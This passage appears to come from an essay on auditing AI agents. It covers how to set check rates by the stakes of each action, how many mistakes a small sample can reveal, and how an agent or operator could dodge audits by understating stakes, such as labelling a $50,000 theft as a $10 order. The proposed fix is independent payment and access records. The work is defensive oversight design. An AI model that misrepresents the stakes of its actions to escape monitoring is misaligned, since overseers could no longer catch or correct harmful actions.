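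### Estimating the stakes

All these savings depend on knowing the stakes before deciding what to check. The amount of a payment is easy to read, but changing a configuration file may do no harm or may lose every customer record. If the auditor rates such a change as a $10 action when the firm could gain $50,000 from it, then with the $100,000 penalty, the chance of a check is 0.01% instead of 33.3%.

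A sample of the low-stakes group can reveal frequent rating mistakes but not rare ones. After 50 checks without a mistake, up to about 6% of the group, or roughly 50 of the 900 small segments, could still be rated wrongly by the rule of three. It may be safer to rate actions by the most harm they could do than by the harm they usually do. An agent that can change other users' permissions could do much more damage than one that can only read public web pages, even if the particular change looks routine.

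The larger problem is that the agent may supply the information about the stakes, for example by labelling its actions as routine or describing them in a summary. Applicants for benefits exaggerate their claims, so the benefits office audits high claims most often. A dishonest agent or operator would instead understate the stakes, so the auditor would have to watch the actions rated as low-stakes.

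Separate rates lose most of their advantage if the firm can label a $50,000 theft as a $10 order and the auditor can't tell without a full check. Every segment could then hide a $50,000 gain, so deterrence requires a 33.3% rate for the whole log, which raises the workload from 4.3 checks back to 333.

The ratings therefore need to come from sources that neither the agent nor its operator controls. The company's payment system can record the amounts, and its access controls can record which files the agent opened and what permissions it used. These records won't be enough to rate some segments, which the auditor can treat as high-stakes. If there are 50 of them, checking a third adds about 17 checks a week, still far fewer than 333.
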